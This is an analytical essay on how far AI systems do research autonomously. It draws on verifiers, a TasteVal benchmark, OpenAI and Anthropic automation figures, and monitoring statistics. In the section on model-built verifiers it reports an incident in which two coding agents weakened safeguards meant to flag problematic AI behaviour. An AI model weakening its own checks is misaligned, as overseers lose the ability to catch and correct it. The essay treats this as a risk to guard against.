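Their alternative doesn't remove human judgement either. In one of their examples, a user wants to get fitter, and the reward could depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Someone still has to decide that these three measurements matter and how much. A system could raise the step count by telling a user with a sprained ankle to take a long walk. People would make far fewer judgements, since they would choose a goal once instead of grading every answer, but each judgement would have more influence.

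Evidence from current models can't settle whether the dependence limits autonomy. Like Silver and Sutton's paper, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critical reply on the Alignment Forum, is about future systems in which reinforcement learning has a much more central role than in models like o3.

### People need outside checks too

People can rely on outside checks and still be autonomous, so the same should be true of machines. A physicist needs experimental evidence to find out whether a particle exists, and a mathematician asks colleagues to read a proof, but we still consider both capable of working independently.

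This reply refutes the view that any reliance on a verifier rules out autonomy, but it doesn't show that models and scientists rely on checks in the same way. A scientist also chooses the instrument, tests whether it works and replaces it if it doesn't. In ordinary RLVR, the developer chooses, tests and replaces the verifier.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared people and models that worked with the same external check. The eight test problems came from AI research and included choosing training data and modelling human preferences. A model or a human expert designed the experiments, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. The designer could see each submission's score on one data set, but a hidden set determined the final result. Each attempt had 40 hours of chip time. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and their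 best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is how much chip time a model needs to match an expert's score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months. Models' speed at matching experts is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass them.

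The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Models may be able to learn this sort of care. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early beforehand.

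A researcher who can predict an experiment's result has less need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The models' accuracy was about halfway between that of always guessing that the score won't change and the limit set by random variation between runs. Models therefore still learn a good deal from running the experiment.

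A separate model classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. Working for forty hours on one chip to maximise a score may not give anyone much opportunity to invent.

OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Human mathematicians also publish sign errors and rely on others to find them. The difference is mostly volume, since a model can produce proofs much faster than people can read them.

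Researchers now depend on models as well. In a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep three months of access to the best agents, though the choice was hypothetical.

### Verifiers that models build

Models can now write verifiers. This could soon remove any limit that comes from relying on people to supply them, but only if the verifiers models write are good enough to learn from.

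Several of the systems that He and colleagues survey pair a model that writes training tasks with one that solves them. In CPMobius (2026), the task writer is a coach whose reward depends on how the solver's performance changes, so it earns reward if a set of exercises raises the solver's score from 40% to 46%. Unlike R-Zero's challenger, the coach earns no reward for confusing questions unless they help the solver improve. But something still has to measure the solver's performance.

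Existing text can also serve as a verifier. One method that He and colleagues describe, RPT, rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of ordinary text, so it can train on trillions of unlabelled tokens. A related method, RLP, has the model write a short chain of reasoning before each prediction and rewards it according to how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. Neither method needs anyone to grade the model's output, but both depend on text that people wrote, and predicting that text well isn't the same as being right, because it contains people's mistakes.

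*TasteVal* includes a more direct test of whether models can build their own checks. For four of the eight problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the visible scores, the scoring program and the accompanying data, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

Both models responded by building their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data was. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and its tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. Both models wrote verifiers easily but found it harder to write ones that measured the right thing.

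A model can also check another model's verifier, but then its judgments need checking too. In the methods that work well, this chain of checks ends in something other than a model's opinion, such as the Python interpreter in Absolute Zero, the proof checker in Lean or the mathematicians' grades in DeepSeekMath-V2. That is no problem in principle, since human science also relies on measurements as a final check. But it does mean that verifiers will be easiest for models to build in subjects that already have a reliable, inexpensive final check, which are the subjects where new verifiers are least needed.

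Agents that can write checks can also weaken them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an incident report from October in which OpenAI said that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour. A laboratory that lets agents maintain their own verifiers needs at least one check that the agents can't edit, so that it can notice when they weaken the others.

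### How much research AI does alone

OpenAI reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes. These are large gains in seven months, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

A change in the mix of tasks probably can't explain the whole increase. Suppose that agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones. For the overall rate to double from 23% to 46% without the agents improving, routine tasks would have to grow from under a tenth of the total to about two-thirds. That is possible, but such a large shift would be surprising among tasks of similar length.

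"Without help" covers only the work between receiving a task and finishing it. In a September report, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. An AI classifier judged the outcomes used for the report's success rates and left out the uncertain ones. If the October figure also excludes uncertain outcomes, it could be too high. For example, if 30 tasks in every 100 had no clear outcome and the agents failed at all of them, a 46% success rate on the other 70 would mean 32% overall.

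People may also be losing their lead in ideas. OpenAI interviewed its researchers, and The Rundown AI reports that they criticised the agents' research judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they said that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

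Anthropic has tried to measure how much of all its AI research and development AI does, not just how often AI succeeds at delegated tasks. Its index uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that other laboratories publish such figures too. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and that none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

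To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. A model's rating of its own company's models is not ideal evidence. Comparing its ratings with staff ratings on a small sample would show how far to trust them.

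| Measure | Who set the goals | Who did the work | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 46% | Researchers, by handing over tasks | Agents, without intervention | In the September version, an AI classifier |
| Anthropic's 26% | Staff, through broad instructions | Claude, under supervision | Claude models, which rated how automated the work was |
| *TasteVal*'s 2.3 | Jaffe and Sherburn | Opus 5.5 designed experiments and Opus 4.8 ran them | A scoring program that people designed |

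People chose the goals in all three cases, but a model did the judging in two of them.

Outside assessment is difficult because much of the evidence is confidential. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined benchmark tasks were rising 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the estimate is right, faster progress on clearly defined tasks doesn't show that AI can decide what to work on.

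### How to measure dependence

The most direct way to measure a system's dependence on a support is to remove only that support and see how much worse the system does. Researchers have done this, at least approximately, for several supports.

| Support removed | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Restyled traces (DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero, AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 77.9% |
| Reference answers (Wilson and colleagues, gain on MATH-500 after 20 steps) | 26.2 points | 23.7 points |
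| Problems from people (Absolute Zero, average for mathematics and coding) | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| A visible score during research (*TasteVal*, Opus 5.0's multiplier) | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Losing the visible score hurt performance by far the most, but that result is also the least certain. With only four problems, neither model's drop was statistically significant. Opus 5.0's multiplier without the score could plausibly have been anywhere from 19% to 104% of its multiplier with it. The researchers also removed the data and the scoring program together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. No human expert worked without the score, either. People might have lost just as much, in which case the drop would mostly reflect how hard research is without a score, rather than a weakness specific to models.

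The other comparisons are also confounded. R1 differed from R1-Zero in much more than its restyled traces, and the two models in the Absolute Zero comparison came from different research groups.

Removing one support at a time can also understate dependence, because supports can replace each other. If a model can learn a skill from either traces or reference answers, removing one has no effect, but removing both leaves it with no way to learn. He et al. found a hint of this in a small model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. It withstood training on its own majority votes much better than a comparable base model did, and the traces seem to have partly made up for the missing answers. To detect such effects, a researcher would have to train the same base model with every combination of supports. Four supports make 16 combinations, which is affordable for a small model but very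 expensive for a large one.

Another approach is to count the human hours that remain at each stage, from writing problems to approving results. Reuse greatly reduces the hours per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each *TasteVal* problem took about 30 hours to design and build. They tested 20 models with six attempts each per problem, so the human work comes to about 15 minutes per attempt and would fall further if they tested more models. An answer key or a reward model also requires less human work per use the more it is reused.

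Counting people's judgements instead of their hours can greatly understate their influence. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 and found that a monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. Those 50 are the highest-priority cases, and a single one could lead the company to stop using a model. A useful count would therefore also record what each judgement decided.

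OpenAI's count of human interventions in successful four-to-eight-hour tasks doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without help. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, and people probably step in most when a task is already going wrong. Laboratories could better estimate how often tasks fail without help by withholding it at random on low-stakes tasks.
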